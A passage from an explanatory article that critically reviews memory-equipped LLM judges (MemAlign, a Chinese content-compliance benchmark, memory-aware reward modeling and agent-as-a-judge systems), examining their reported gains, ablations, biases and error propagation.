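Here x and y are the judge's and the expert's grades, with means μ and variances σ². If an expert gives four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the coefficient is 0.71 although both rank the responses identically. Correcting the judge's leniency would raise it to 1. Comparing MemAlign with a one-line instruction to grade more strictly would show how much of the gain comes from correcting leniency, but Nosov and colleagues don't report that comparison.

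The notebooks all came from one assistant, so the judges were tested only on new examples of a familiar kind. Genie Code can also write several notebooks for the same task. If the 50 included some of these, a judge may have stored a notebook very similar to one in the test. Nosov and colleagues don't say whether they kept notebooks for the same task on the same side of the split.

### What each store adds

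Nosov and colleagues expected the stored cases to do harm, because machine-learning notebooks vary so much that the nearest of about 38 stored notebooks might not be very similar to the new one. They therefore removed the cases and kept the rules, but the judge got worse on almost every criterion. The gain on missing data disappeared. On logging, where the original judge had been nearly perfect, the error rose more than sixfold. The logging figures are consistent with a set of 48 notebooks, on which the total disagreement grew from 3 points to 19. Rules can evidently make a good judge worse without cases that show how to apply them.

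Nosov and colleagues conclude that both stores are essential, but they never removed the rules. In its earlier post, Databricks removed each store in turn, and performance dropped both times, but only on the criterion about industry jargon. The only evidence that rules add anything to retrieved cases comes from that criterion. If the rules add little, MemAlign is essentially a judge with retrieved examples.

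### A similar memory for legal compliance

Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), a team outside Databricks, used the same design in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* to evaluate 20 language models. Their judges learned from legal experts, and each judge has separate stores for rules, cases and unresolved cases.

In one of several corrections published in full, a user asks how public-relations teams can use false information to damage somebody's reputation. The model GLM-4.7 declines to give instructions but describes how such campaigns work and how to recognise them. A judge got this case wrong, and the expert commented that the response shouldn't count as a refusal because it analysed the subject from an academic and defensive point of view. The language model DeepSeek then wrote a rule that a response counts as an answer if it declines to give operational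 help but goes on to offer lawful explanation or defensive advice. It also wrote up the case with the corrected verdict. The system checks each new rule for conflicts with existing ones before storing it.

The researchers gave the judges 50 such corrections, then tested the judges on 249 other questions, using the majority verdict of three legal experts as the right answer. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

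| Judge | Violations found, out of 22 | False alarms | Errors in total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, no memory | 13 | 5 | 14 | 94.4% |
| One judge with memory | 18 | 7 | 11 | 95.6% |
| Vote of three judges with memory | 21 | 2 | 3 | 98.8% |

A judge that approved everything would have been right 91.2% of the time, so most of what changed doesn't show up in overall accuracy. With memory, the single judge found five more violations but raised two more false alarms. It made three fewer errors in total, a gain of 1.2 points with a margin of error of at least 2.1 under the paired test described earlier. The largest improvement came when three judges voted, but Cui and colleagues don't report the same vote without memory. Voting alone might have removed many of the errors.

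### Relevant material can still mislead

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* stores facts about users instead of corrections, but these facts enter a model's input in much the same way. They led a published reward model to choose the personalised answer in 81% of pairs, while people chose it in 45%.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a pair of answers that shows how personalisation can go wrong. A user with a presentation due the next afternoon asks when to set aside time for it. The personalised answer uses a stored note that the user is most productive around noon, and suggests working from 12 to 2. The ordinary answer, which uses no notes, suggests two blocks of work, a break and a run-through. The user much preferred the ordinary answer, although the note was relevant to the question.

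The researchers put the notes in the same message as the question. A reward model trained on ordinary prompts may favor answers that address everything in that message, so mentioning the notes would raise the score. The 81% also overstates how often this would matter in everyday use, because the researchers selected pairs in which the notes made a substantial difference.

A GPT-5.2 judge with the same notes also favoured the personalised answers, choosing them 67.2% of the time. The researchers then gave it written criteria drawn from other people's choices and told it not to reward personal references for their own sake. This raised its accuracy only slightly, from 58.1% to 59.6%, or four or five more correct choices in 291 pairs.

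The researchers did much better, reaching the 72.8% accuracy mentioned earlier, when they had a model score each pair on about a dozen such criteria and fitted a weight to each criterion from other participants' choices. This suggests that knowing the criteria is less difficult than deciding how much each should count. MemAlign leaves that decision to the judge, which has to weigh all the rules at once. The two largest fitted weights were for the number of headings and the relative length of the answers, two of the usual shortcuts.

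### Errors that spread from one verdict to the next

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, review judges that gather evidence in several steps, for example by running code or searching the web. They warn that a memory can carry a mistake from one step or case to the next, and that the final verdict may still look well supported. If such a judge misreads a log and wrongly notes that a program passed its tests, every later check that uses the note starts with that mistake.

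Adding a memory did not improve *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), a system that checks whether coding assistants have met a list of requirements. Its agreement with human evaluators went from 88.52% to 87.97%. The percentages imply about 366 requirements, so the difference is two verdicts, too few to show that the memory did harm. The researchers suspect that once the judge had marked one requirement as met, it passed related ones too easily. They could have tested this by putting false verdicts in the memory and counting how many later verdicts changed.

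The first version of the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (You et al., 2026) lists consistent judgement among the benefits of memory. But memory makes verdicts consistent by making later ones follow earlier ones, which also spreads errors. MemAlign limits this danger by taking its corrections from experts instead of the judge's own past verdicts. Its rules are still a language model's interpretation of what the experts wrote, though, so a misunderstanding would affect every later verdict until somebody noticed it.

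### Conflicting and outdated entries

Experts don't always agree, and a store can't resolve their disagreements. In the notebook study, the experts disagreed most on the criterion of exploring the data, which was also the only one where removing the stored cases may have helped. Cui and colleagues send unclear cases to their third store. When an expert's only comment on a verdict was "hard to say", the system wrote no rule and recorded the case there as unresolved. This seems sensible, but the researchers didn't test the third store separately.

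You et al. also warn that stored verdicts can keep outdated judgements in use, and they call for explicit policies for revising and deleting what judges store. There is little evidence on how much this problem matters, partly because most of the judges in their survey keep only a short record of the current evaluation and few reuse experience from earlier cases.

People's verdicts can go out of date quickly, or may never have been firm. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. Even when their first preference was strong, they repeated it 74% of the time. Retrieving several cases averages out some of this instability, while a rule based on a single comment does not. If each of five stored verdicts independently had a 68% chance of matching the person's current view, the majority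 would match it 81% of the time.

MLflow's tool for removing feedback also removes what the judge learned from it, but someone first has to identify the outdated cases. The documentation doesn't explain what happens to a rule based on several comments when a developer removes only one of them.
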